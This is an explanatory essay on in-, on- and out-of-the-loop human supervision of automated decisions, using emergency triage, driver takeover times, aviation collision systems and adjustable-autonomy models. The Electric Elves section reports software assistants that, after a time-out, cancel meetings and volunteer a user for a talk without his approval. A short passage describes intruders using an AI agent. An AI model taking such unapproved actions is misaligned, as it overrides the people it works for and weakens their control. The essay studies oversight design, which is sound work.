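# Human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop control in urgent triage decisions

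## What the supervision levels mean and how triage sorts cases

The three supervision levels describe the role people have when an automated system makes decisions. In human-in-the-loop control, the system waits for a person's approval before each action. In human-on-the-loop control, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop or reverse the action in time. In human-out-of-the-loop control, the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect, but people set the rules beforehand and audit afterwards. The word "loop" probably comes from control engineering, where a machine repeatedly measures and corrects its own state. Choosing a level is hardest when cases arrive faster than people can examine them and some cannot wait. Triage addresses the same problem by sorting cases by urgency and need when nobody can handle them all at once, as hospital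 emergency departments do every day.

Software can take over part of that sorting. *Deep Attention Model for Triage of Emergency Department Patients* (Gligorijevic, Stojanovic and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network, trained on an urban hospital's records, that predicted how many tests and treatments an arriving patient would need more accurately than the triage nurses did. Suppose a department connects such a program to its waiting list. A 61-year-old man limps in with a swollen ankle after a fall at home. The program predicts that he will need little more than an X-ray and assigns him to the slower queue for patients who can safely wait. But he takes insulin, and his blood sugar, which was low enough to make him fall, is still dropping.

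With the triage nurse in the loop, the assignment appears on her screen as a proposal, and the man stays at her desk until she accepts it. She may notice the insulin on his medication list and test his blood sugar. With a nurse on the loop, the assignment takes effect at once. She watches a board showing everyone in the queue and can pull him out of it. If she does so within, say, 15 minutes, he gets sugar before he passes out. With everyone out of the loop, nobody looks at the assignment until a clinician calls his name two hours later. The hospital wrote rules in advance (no newborns in the slow queue, perhaps) and reviews a sample of assignments every month. The program makes the same mistake in all three versions, but the chance of correcting it in time to help him differs.

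### Three levels and ten steps

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, tie the choice of level mainly to time. Approval before every action suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. A supervisor on the loop makes more sense where human decisions may come too slowly and not every action needs approval. Leaving the person out may be appropriate where the system cannot regularly communicate with an operator. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, add that a person may also be left out for lacking the local knowledge or reaction time to respond well, as when a car overrides its driver to avoid a collision. They also note that constant approval creates bottlenecks, and that a person who has to weigh in at every step may not know enough to add anything.

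These three terms condense a scale of ten degrees of automation. The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which studied how a human operator and a computer can share control of a remote underwater vehicle. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revisited it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reprints it in the form below. The right-hand column gives the nearest supervision level, though the match is approximate.

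| Step | What the computer does | Nearest supervision level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None: the person does everything |
| 2–4 | Lists all the options, or a few, or suggests one | None: the person decides and acts, with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop, if the time is long enough |
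| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop only if the person can still undo the action |
| 8–9 | Acts, then informs the person on request, or only when its own program calls for it | Usually out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

Steps 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out. At each of these steps, the machine has already acted, and whether the person can do anything about it depends on how reversible the action is, which the scale leaves out.

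A system can also operate at different levels for different tasks. Cummings explains that Parasuraman and colleagues applied the ten steps to every stage of handling information, from perceiving a situation to acting on it, and not just to the decision. The program in the emergency department could collect the man's pulse and blood pressure and compute his rating with no human involvement, but still wait for a nurse before moving him. So "on the loop" properly describes one decision within a product, which may contain dozens of decisions.

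Critics say such scales divide work between human and machine but neglect how the two might collaborate. Cummings grants that the scales are imperfect, but says that nobody meant them as rigid design criteria and that they gave engineers a language for debating designs. The three loop terms serve the same purpose less precisely. They are adequate for a first conversation about a system, but much less suitable for deciding whether to put it into use.

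### When a correction comes too late

People define these terms differently, and they disagree most about corrections made after a decision. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) offers an "AI Assessment Catalog" for developers and auditors, with four levels instead of three. The extra level, "human control", covers systems that only assist and cannot start anything without confirmation. In this scheme, on-the-loop systems normally run without human involvement. A person cannot intervene at every point but can later correct, override or compensate for the system's decisions. The examples given are spam filters, automated credit decisions and fraud detectors, though a fraud detector counts as out of the loop if nobody can override its decisions afterwards.

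*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) distinguishes on-the-loop from out-of-the-loop systems by how much humans supervise them. A system is on the loop if a human supervises it but usually doesn't need to intervene to keep it running, and out of the loop if humans rarely or never monitor it or intervene. These definitions do not depend on timing.

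These definitions could count a nurse as on the loop even when she cannot help the man with the ankle. Suppose she reviews the day's assignments each evening and moves up anyone the program rated too low, but he has a seizure in the waiting room before she reaches his name. She was on the loop under the catalog's definition, since she could correct the decision afterwards. Or suppose she watches the board all day but cannot change it. She may well count as on the loop under the definition Gipiškis and colleagues use, since she supervises.

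The catalog's definition works well enough for spam, because someone who retrieves a message from the spam folder has usually lost only time. Urgent decisions need a stricter definition. From here on, a person is on the loop only if an override (stopping, changing or reversing what the system does) can still change the outcome. Correcting the record does not qualify, and correction after the harm counts as auditing. Auditing is still worth doing because it can lead to compensation for the person harmed and better rules for later cases.

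Under the stricter definition, the supervision level depends on the case as well as the machine, so a product description alone can't establish it. A nurse who checks the board every twenty minutes is on the loop for a patient with a sprain but out of the loop for one who will stop breathing in ten minutes, even though both are in the same queue under the same program. The line between the levels is also not always sharp. A bank that refuses a loan on Monday and grants it on Thursday has reversed its decision, but the applicant may have lost the flat in between. I would rather accept that ambiguity than use a definition that counts the evening nurse as supervising the seizure case.

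### How an emergency department sorts patients

Most emergency departments in the United States triage with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that the physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel conceived in 1998. Level 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decision points that the triage nurse works through in order.

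- Decision point A: does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? Assisted breathing, defibrillation and an adrenaline injection for a severe allergic reaction all count. A scan does not, because it diagnoses and does not treat. If the answer is yes, the patient is level 1.
- Decision point B: is the situation high-risk? The nurse looks for a patient who could easily deteriorate, who is newly confused or lethargic, or who is in severe pain or distress. Chest pain that suggests a heart problem belongs here, even if the patient needs no immediate rescue. So does a suicidal patient. If yes, level 2.
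- Decision point C: how many different types of resource will the patient use before staff can discharge, admit or transfer them? Two or more make level 3, one makes level 4 and none makes level 5. The nurse counts types and not individual tests, so two blood tests are one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray are two. Tablets, crutches and bedside tests count as nothing.
- Decision point D: are the vital signs dangerous? For an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider and perhaps raise the level.

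Urgency alone therefore decides levels 1 and 2. A patient with severe low blood sugar belongs in level 1, even though they may need just one injection of dextrose and go home the same day. The nurse considers expected resource need only after judging a patient stable, and uses it to separate levels 3 to 5. This allows the department to send someone who has lost an inhaler and wants a new prescription to a different area from someone who needs blood tests and a scan.

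The man with the ankle injury shows where this sorting can go wrong. He is talking, so he passes point A. A nurse who notices that he is slow to answer would stop at point B and assign him level 2. If she misses it, she would count one X-ray at point C and assign level 4, and only a fast pulse at point D might make her reconsider. A program that predicts resource use addresses only the question at point C, and the finger-prick test that would reveal his problem does not count as a resource.

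Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) measured both by comparing the levels nurses assigned with what later happened to the patients. A level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if they later needed a critical intervention, such as a ventilator or certain emergency drugs, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two types of resource. Across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. Among level 3 patients who should have been level 2 because they needed an emergency drug of the second-highest tier, about half received concentrated dextrose, which treats low blood sugar, and more than half of those were on insulin or a similar medicine.

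Some of these errors were unavoidable, because they were identified in hindsight and the nurse could not always have known at the door exactly what the patient would need. Under-triage delays care for someone who is seriously ill, and the harm can be permanent. Over-triage uses up tests and beds, which does a little harm to everyone else who is waiting. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether nearly nine over-triaged patients for every under-triaged one is sensible caution or waste.

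### Sorting patients and sorting decisions

"Triage" can mean sorting patients or sorting decisions among supervision levels, and each raises a separate question. The first is whether a machine may sort patients, which depends largely on how accurate it is. The second is how an organisation should assign supervision levels to decisions across all the machine's jobs, including sorting patients. A hospital that has approved triage software has answered the first question but may not have considered the second.

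Decisions can be ranked by the same two measures as patients. Urgency is how fast the expected harm grows while a decision waits. Resource need is how much scarce staff time, equipment or treatment a case will use. For example, the department's program might summon the resuscitation team to a patient who has stopped breathing, reserve the only free scanner for an hour, or place people in the slower queue. The summons cannot wait for approval, and a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of the team's time. The scanner booking can usually wait a minute for approval, and it keeps the scanner from other patients, so requiring approval first is reasonable. Any harm from a place in the slower queue builds gradually, so for most patients a nurse on the loop has time to change it.

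The analogy with patients fails for the most urgent decisions. Under the Emergency Severity Index, the most urgent patients get human attention first. But the most urgent decisions often can't wait for a person's approval, so people have less say beforehand and do more of their work by writing the rules. Someone who assumes that urgent decisions, like urgent patients, need the most human involvement may add an approval step where delay does the most harm.

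Good triage rates patients by need rather than by available capacity, and this habit does carry over to supervising decisions. The Emergency Nurses Association dropped two questions from decision point B in the 2023 edition because nurses in crowded departments had been rating patients by the number of free beds. A shortage of reviewers does not make a decision less urgent or less in need of checking, just as a full department does not make a patient less ill. An organisation that lowers its ratings to fit its staffing will no longer be able to see the shortage of reviewers.

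### Being informed and being in control

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop is the wrong metaphor for nearly all the decision systems now in use. Their title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to suppliers mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe, without saying what the human can do. Laws that apply only to fully automated decisions give suppliers another reason to mention one. The metaphor helps suppliers do this, they argue, because it has two meanings. A colleague who keeps someone "in the loop" passes on information and normally expects no action, whereas a control loop, like the one between an operator and a remote vehicle, carries information one way and instructions back the other. People hear "human in the loop" and picture control, but the system may provide only information. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than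 a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses occurring in decision tasks.

Much of this is right. Methnani and colleagues had already argued that a human presence is not enough for control, since the person may know too little to influence the process rationally or may control only one part of it. If the hospital advertises the nurse as oversight when she cannot change the board, that is humanwashing. Steps 7 to 9 of the old automation scale can also lead people to mistake a human presence for control, because they grade how well informed the person is after the machine has acted.

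A triage queue has the return path that a control loop needs and that Wilson and colleagues say decision systems lack, because a new instruction can still help a patient who is waiting. The man with the ankle is still in the waiting room, and the Emergency Nurses Association allows for an amended level if a patient's condition changes before a clinician has seen them. The objection does hold for a decision that takes full effect at once.

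The terms can stay if they specify who can change what, and by when. A supplier who says only that a human is on the loop has not given this information. Wilson and colleagues similarly call for attention to who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. With the triage nurse in the loop, she can change the man's assignment before it takes effect. With a nurse on the loop, she can change his place in the queue until he loses consciousness. With everyone out of the loop, nobody can change anything for him, though a committee can change the rule next month for other people.

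The deadline for the nurse to act is the hardest part to establish. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales attach a waiting time to each level, but the Emergency Severity Index does not, so a nurse cannot tell from a level 4 how long she has. To know whether she is on the loop, a hospital has to work out that time and then find out how long she takes to act.

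## Testing whether a person can step in before it is too late

A hospital has to compare the intervention window with the response time to find out whether a nurse is on the loop. The intervention window runs from the first sign that a person should step in until stepping in no longer helps. The response time is how long the person takes to notice that sign, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The system is on-the-loop if a person would usually finish responding within the window and out-of-the-loop if not, however the supplier labels it.

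*Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter on medical devices from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, also treats a device as autonomous if its user has no means of intervening in time. It gives an example in which autonomy may be safer. A surgeon supervising a robot that operates on eyes may know too little about its state to correct it quickly, so regular reviews of its results may protect patients better than the surgeon's supervision. A hospital can reasonably use such a robot, but it should not count the surgeon's presence as a safeguard.

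### The four parts of a response

Suppose the triage program puts a patient with a falling oxygen reading in the slower queue, and her row on the board turns amber. The nurse has to look at the board (noticing), work out that the reading is real and not caused by a loose finger clip (understanding), choose between moving the patient up the queue and going straight to her (deciding), and get oxygen to her (acting). The response time runs until the oxygen is flowing, so it includes any delay after the nurse clicks a button, such as ten minutes for a porter to find a bed.

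Timing each part of an intervention separately helps because delays in different parts have different remedies. A louder alarm helps a nurse notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't shorten her wait if she needs a doctor's permission to change the queue.

Research on self-driving cars offers some of the most detailed measurements of how quickly people can take over from automation. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. One group drove by hand. For the others, the car drove itself at 120 km/h until an alarm and a symbol signalled them to take over. Until then, some had been watching the road, some reading on a tablet and some playing Tetris.

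Among the most distracted drivers, it took 3 to 4 seconds for 90% to look at the road, 6 to 7 for 90% to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and 7 to 8 for 90% to switch off the automation. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, so some drivers took control of the car before checking what was behind it. People in a hurry can act before they understand the situation, and a test that times only the action will count this as a success.

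### An average that fits the window

Suppose clinicians study past cases and conclude that a patient like the woman in the queue has six minutes from the first low reading before she suffers lasting harm. The department then runs ten unannounced drills, timing the nurse from when the row turns amber to when oxygen is flowing. The responses take 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 8 and 11 minutes. Two of the ten come too late, even though the average is 4.5 minutes. At that rate, if the program makes this mistake a hundred times a year, about twenty patients will suffer lasting harm even though a supervisor is on duty.

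The average doesn't show this because response times have a long tail. Nobody can do the job in much less than two minutes, but a busy person can take far longer. In the two late drills, the nurse was behind a curtain with another patient and took six minutes in one and nine in the other just to notice. Better software at her desk would not have helped, but a pager might have.

The nurse usually finishes in time, in four drills out of five. Whether that puts her on the loop depends on the share the department requires, which it should set before it sees the results, and set higher where the harm is permanent. Kuehn and colleagues used 90% when they concluded that drivers need more than eight seconds, and the nurse would fail at that level. If the department accepts 80%, it has to treat the remaining fifth as out-of-the-loop cases and write rules that protect those patients without her.

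Ten drills are also too few to show how often responses are late. If one response in five is late, ten drills still have an 11% chance (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times) of all finishing in time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one response in twenty is late, the department would need 59 drills in a row without a late one. It should hold some of them at the busiest hours, when more patients are waiting and the nurse is likely to be slower.

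The window for stepping in also varies between patients. A patient with damaged lungs may have three minutes instead of six, and five of the ten responses would come too late for her. The department therefore needs to know how often the response takes longer than the window in the same case, which it can't work out from the average response time and the average window.

### How long drivers take to regain control

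*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from the alarm, or the hazard itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They yielded 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers' times must have varied even more.

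The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. People with more time to respond generally took longer, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they feel they need to. A slow response in a relaxed test is therefore weak evidence that someone would be slow in an emergency.

Other differences matter for how to run a drill. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over, and drivers were a full second faster the second time they took over than the first. A department that drills the same nurse every week will measure a well-practised nurse and may learn little about the nurse who covers for her. Conditions with slower averages also had wider spreads, so whatever delays the typical driver also tends to make very slow responses more common. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

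Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take back control when nothing was wrong, as at a planned motorway exit, after either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. The drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, as Claims Journal (2017) reported, and were slower and more variable after reading. Part of that range is probably due to drivers taking their time. But Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, note that some drivers have needed up to 15 seconds even in urgent situations.

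These figures mostly measure the time until the driver first moves the wheel or pedal, before the car has avoided anything. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and compared drivers' response times with the warning times that researchers recommended. This delay, which the field calls takeover time, averaged 2.65 seconds across ten experiments, less than a third of the recommended warning time. Most of the remaining 6 seconds was for steering and braking, with some margin for comfort.

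In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) also tested a fixed warning of seven seconds, a common choice in this research. Each of 57 people took control nine times at 100 km/h to steer around a crash, on a road that was empty or carried 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. In denser traffic, drivers came closer to a collision, braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe, so the fixed warning did not give them the same chance on every road. Drivers did best with about five to six seconds left after their first movement, and the researchers propose adding that margin to a prediction of how long the particular driver will take to respond.

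### In, on and out of the loop at the wheel

Driving researchers use the three loop terms in a different sense. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) wrote their definitions in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* after a series of meetings where researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan disagreed even about what "the loop" was. The definitions depend on whether the driver physically controls the car and whether they are monitoring the driving situation.

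- In the loop: the driver controls the car and monitors the situation.
- On the loop: the automation controls the car, but the driver monitors the situation.
- Out of the loop: the driver is not monitoring the situation, whether or not they control the car.

Merat and colleagues use "monitoring" to mean understanding how the situation will develop, which takes more than looking at the road. They treat the three states as points on a continuum. Under their definition, someone who steers by hand while daydreaming is out of the loop, although no automation is involved.

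These definitions describe the driver's state of mind but not how much time the driver has to respond. If an automated car swerves towards a barrier half a second away, Merat and colleagues would place an attentive driver on the loop because she is monitoring, but the time test would place her out of it because nobody can respond that fast. The definitions are still useful for the first two parts of the response, noticing and understanding, because researchers can check these with eye-trackers and cameras as well as with questions. A supervisor needs both attention and time, and attention fades over long uneventful shifts, so a fresh volunteer in a five-minute test may notice a problem sooner than a tired employee.

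Merat and colleagues also discuss cars that let the driver read until an alarm sounds, which takes the driver out of the loop by design. They suggest that such drivers may in practice need to stay on the loop to be ready for the alarm, and they call for more studies of whether people can go safely from "out" to "in" without that intermediate stage. Some drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' simulator did not take over within ten seconds, at which point the car stopped itself.

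### From one second to several hours

Automatic emergency braking in cars has the shortest timescale considered here. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about 0.9 seconds at its original speed. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who knew they had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. If the system requested approval at the last moment when braking could still prevent a collision, the average driver would give it at about the moment of impact.

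A driver would not have time to veto the braking either, so the driver is out of the loop for that second, even with both hands on the wheel. Still, in American police records, cars with automatic braking and a collision warning have had roughly half as many rear-end crashes as similar cars without them.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter takes control from a pilot who is about to hit terrain, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Hobbs and Li report that by 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since entering service in 2014. Its designers ranked its duties in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The system therefore waits until after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, then acts in the short time left, so it does not reduce the time the pilot has to act.

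This arrangement largely avoids the choice between human and machine, but it is possible only where the machine can finish the job in less time than a person would need. The machine must also intervene sparingly. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who thought that one mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Collision advisories on airliners leave pilots tens of seconds to act. The equipment, TCAS, tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. On most aircraft a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, and the designers assumed that the pilot would start within five seconds.

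On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing courses at the same height above Überlingen, in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning and his main telephone lines. He noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his order without knowing about the TCAS instructions. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

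The time test detects failures like the controller's, because he noticed too late to keep the aircraft safely apart. But the Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to start a manoeuvre that they could have begun in five. They heard the instruction to climb, but a person was also telling them to descend, and they had trouble deciding which to follow. They would probably have passed a drill with one clear alarm, so tests of response time should include conflicting instructions.

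After the accident, international rules made clear that pilots must follow the advisory even when a controller tells them otherwise. The rule gave pilots no more time to respond, but it removed most of the decisions they had to make.

After a computer is hacked, the time a person has to step in can be minutes or days. Security software can isolate the machine by cutting all its network connections except the one to the security team, who can restore the rest after checking. If the software waits for approval, the intruder can keep working.

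A delay in human approval matters more when the intruder is faster, and AI has increased intruders' speed. Lorica (2026), in the newsletter article *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, mentions an intrusion in which attackers did about two weeks of human work in less than ten hours. In another case, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators reconstructed some 17,600 actions by an AI agent over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. An analyst who takes half an hour to study an alert and approve isolating the affected system would give such an intruder time for about 80 more actions.

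A team that reads its alerts every morning might well interrupt a two-week intrusion, but a ten-hour intrusion that begins in the evening can be over before anyone arrives. The team would have gone from on the loop to out of it because the attackers got faster, even though its staff, software and procedures stayed the same. An organisation that passed the time test last year therefore has to measure again how long it has to intervene.

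### Ways to widen the window

The simplest way to give a person more time to step in is to warn them sooner. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) includes research in which earlier requests to take over led to safer responses. The emergency department could turn a row amber when the oxygen reading begins to fall instead of waiting until it is low. But earlier signs are less certain, and people learn to ignore false alarms. The review of 100 articles found that drivers did better with more warning only up to a point. If the warning comes much too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

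A system can also begin with a step that someone can undo, such as isolating a computer from the rest of the network. The analyst then no longer has to act before the intruder spreads, and only has to catch a mistaken isolation before it does harm. For an office laptop, the analyst may have all afternoon. Similarly, a bank can suspend a doubtful payment for an hour instead of rejecting it. The step has to be reversible in practice, though. For example, a shutdown that wipes the computer's memory may destroy evidence the analyst needs.

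A holding action stops a situation from getting worse, or slows its decline, while the person decides. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h with a blocked lane seven seconds ahead. If it holds its speed until the driver responds, about one in ten of the most distracted drivers may still be reaching for the controls after seven seconds, and some of the others will have too little time left to brake or steer. If it instead brakes gently from the moment the alarm sounds, at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the blockage in ten seconds, at 48 km/h. This gives the driver three more seconds, and the slower car needs far less road to stop. In the emergency department, a nurse could seat every patient with an uncertain rating opposite her desk, with a clip on one finger to measure blood oxygen, until she has time to check them.

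Holding actions also work only for a limited time. A car stopped in a motorway lane is safe only until the next vehicle comes round the bend. If a hospital server can stay off the network for an hour before the wards run short of test results, the analyst has an hour to decide whether to reconnect it.

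## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of error

Even when a nurse can respond in time, waiting for her may do more harm than letting the program decide. The choice between requiring her approval, having her supervise and letting the program act alone therefore depends on more than her response time. It also depends on how often she and the program are wrong, and on how much harm a mistake or each minute of waiting does. A research group in California learned this after giving its members software assistants that followed a simpler rule.

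### An assistant with a fixed rule

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that ten researchers at the University of Southern California used in their daily work. Each had a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Most often, it had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but might be walking across campus and not looking at a screen.

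The first version of Friday learned from users' past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which left colleagues sitting in the meeting room not knowing whether to start. The researchers then added a time-out, so that Friday decided for itself after five minutes without an answer. This worked better, but one user's Friday ran out of time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give. The learned rules also led one Friday to cancel a meeting with the division director and another to postpone a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

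Waiting forever for an answer makes sense only if delay does no harm. Setting the same five-minute limit for every question doesn't make sense, because some wrong guesses do more harm than others. Wrongly cancelling a meeting, for example, is much worse than wrongly postponing it by 15 minutes.

Some current advice still ignores the harm that delay can cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building AI systems that act by themselves, recommends asking a person when the system's confidence is low, when the action is irreversible or when it would exceed a spending limit. The omission hardly matters for an email that can wait, but a system that followed this rule in triage could leave a patient who cannot breathe untreated while it waited for an answer.

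### Four quantities and a formula

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a calculation based on four quantities:

- the quality of each party's decision, which combines the chance of each outcome with its value;
- the chance that the person will reply by a given time;
- the cost of waiting, which may rise slowly or quickly;
- the cost of buying time with a holding action, such as postponing the meeting, and how much time it buys.

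The expected utility of a plan is the average value it would produce over many similar cases. For a plan s, they write it as:

EU(s) = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

Here t is the time since the decision came up. P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t from whoever has control, EQ(t) is the expected quality of that party's decision, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until then. The calculation subtracts W(t) from EQ(t) at each possible reply time, weights the difference by P(t), and integrates the results over time.

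If the machine asks a person, waits until time T and then decides for itself, the formula has two parts, with h for the human and m for the machine:

EU = ∫₀^T P(t) × [EQₕ(t) − W(t)] dt + (chance of no reply by T) × [EQₘ(T) − W(T)]

A holding action carries a fixed penalty but returns the harm from further waiting to an earlier, lower level. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, another minute without a reply does only as much harm as it would have done 15 minutes before the original start time.

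The triage program shows why a planned sequence can work better than a single choice between person and machine. Suppose it has to decide where to send a patient, and a wrong decision does 100 units of harm. The program is wrong in 5% of cases and the nurse in 2%, and each minute of delay does 0.5 units of harm. For 80% of requests, the nurse is at her desk and answers in one minute. Otherwise, she is with another patient and takes 16 minutes, so her mean response time is 4 minutes.

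If the program decides alone, the average loss is 5. If it always waits for the nurse, the loss is 4, of which 2 comes from her errors and 2 from the delay. If it queries the nurse, waits one minute and then acts, the loss is 2.5 when she answers and 5.5 when she doesn't, which averages 3.1. The department keeps most of the benefit of her judgement and avoids the long waits. If an assistant can start oxygen after that first minute, which adds 0.3 to the loss, and keep the patient stable for the next 15 minutes, the program can wait for the nurse even when she is away, and the average loss falls to 2.56.

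The time-out works here because a minute's silence means that the nurse is away and will take another 15 minutes. If she were equally likely to answer in any minute, however long she had already taken, the silence would not change the expected wait. Scerri and colleagues show that if the cost of waiting also rises at a constant rate, a machine that was right to hand over the decision should never take it back. A time-out is therefore worth having when the cost of waiting accelerates or when a long silence makes a reply less likely.

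The Electric Elves researchers assumed that the cost of waiting rises exponentially. For a small meeting with the user in her office, they calculated a utility of 14.8 if Friday decided alone, −277 if it asked and waited without limit, and 41.9 if it asked and later acted. For a large meeting where the user would mostly listen, with her away from the department, the utility was 14.6 if Friday decided alone. Asking first did not raise it, and asking and also postponing the meeting lowered it to 7.7. The size of the −277 depends on the exponential assumption, so only its direction should carry over to other settings.

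Over seven months, the deployed assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and they did not repeat the earlier failures after the new method replaced the old rule. Their remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison within the designers' own research group, and a badly handled meeting does little harm.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend models of this kind for today's AI agents, but say they must also account for reversibility, permissions and whether a person is available. In the 2002 model, whoever had control made a final decision. Scerri and colleagues left for later work the case that matters for a supervisor on the loop, where the machine acts and the user can reverse the action.

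### The expected loss at each supervision level

A simpler calculation, which compares expected losses, can include that case if every minute of waiting adds the same loss. Let L be the loss from an error, pₘ and pₕ the error rates of the machine and the person, c the loss per minute of delay, and τ the person's mean response time.

- In the loop: pₕL + cτ. The department bears the person's errors and the delay.
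- Out of the loop: pₘL. It bears the machine's errors.
- On the loop: pₘL × (1 − qv) + k. It bears the machine's errors less what overrides recover, where q is the share of errors the supervisor catches and v is the share of their loss that she recovers. The overhead k covers monitoring, including the price of her time, and the harm from overriding decisions that were right.

With the same error rates and response time as before, the cost of delay might be 3 per minute for a patient struggling to breathe, 0.5 for one with a worsening infection and 0.01 for one who needs a routine follow-up. Suppose a supervisor catches 40% of the program's errors and recovers 80% of the loss from those she catches, with an overhead of 0.5. Her overrides reduce the program's error cost of 5 by 5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the total cost with supervision is 5 − 1.6 + 0.5 = 3.9. If the harm is done before anyone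 can react, she recovers nothing and the total is 5.5.

| Cost of a minute's delay | Approval first | Machine alone | Supervision, if overrides work | Supervision, if the harm is immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.04 | 5 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

Approval is by far the worst choice for the patient struggling to breathe and clearly the best for the routine follow-up. In the middle row, supervision beats approval by only 0.1, which is too little to rely on when every input is an estimate.

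High stakes alone do not justify requiring human approval before the machine acts. Requiring approval is better than letting the machine act alone when (pₘ − pₕ)L is greater than cτ. With these error rates and a four-minute response, an error must do more harm than about 133 minutes of delay for approval to be worthwhile. In the three rows, an error does as much harm as 33, 200 and 10,000 minutes of delay. If both the error and the delay became ten times as harmful, these figures would stay the same, and so would the choice.

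Scerri et al. found a related pattern when they varied the value placed on the time of the user's colleagues. As that value rose, Friday would ask its user in more situations at first, and then in fewer. When the value was low, mistakes did too little harm to justify a question, and when it was very high, waiting for an answer was too risky.

The simple calculation uses the mean response time, which is reliable only if harm grows at a steady rate. In the earlier drills, the nurse's average was within the six-minute window, but two of her ten responses were not. If a response within six minutes caused no loss and a later one caused a loss of 100, the average loss from delay would be 20, but calculating it from her mean response time would give zero. When harm rises suddenly, the department needs to use the full distribution of response times, as the integral does.

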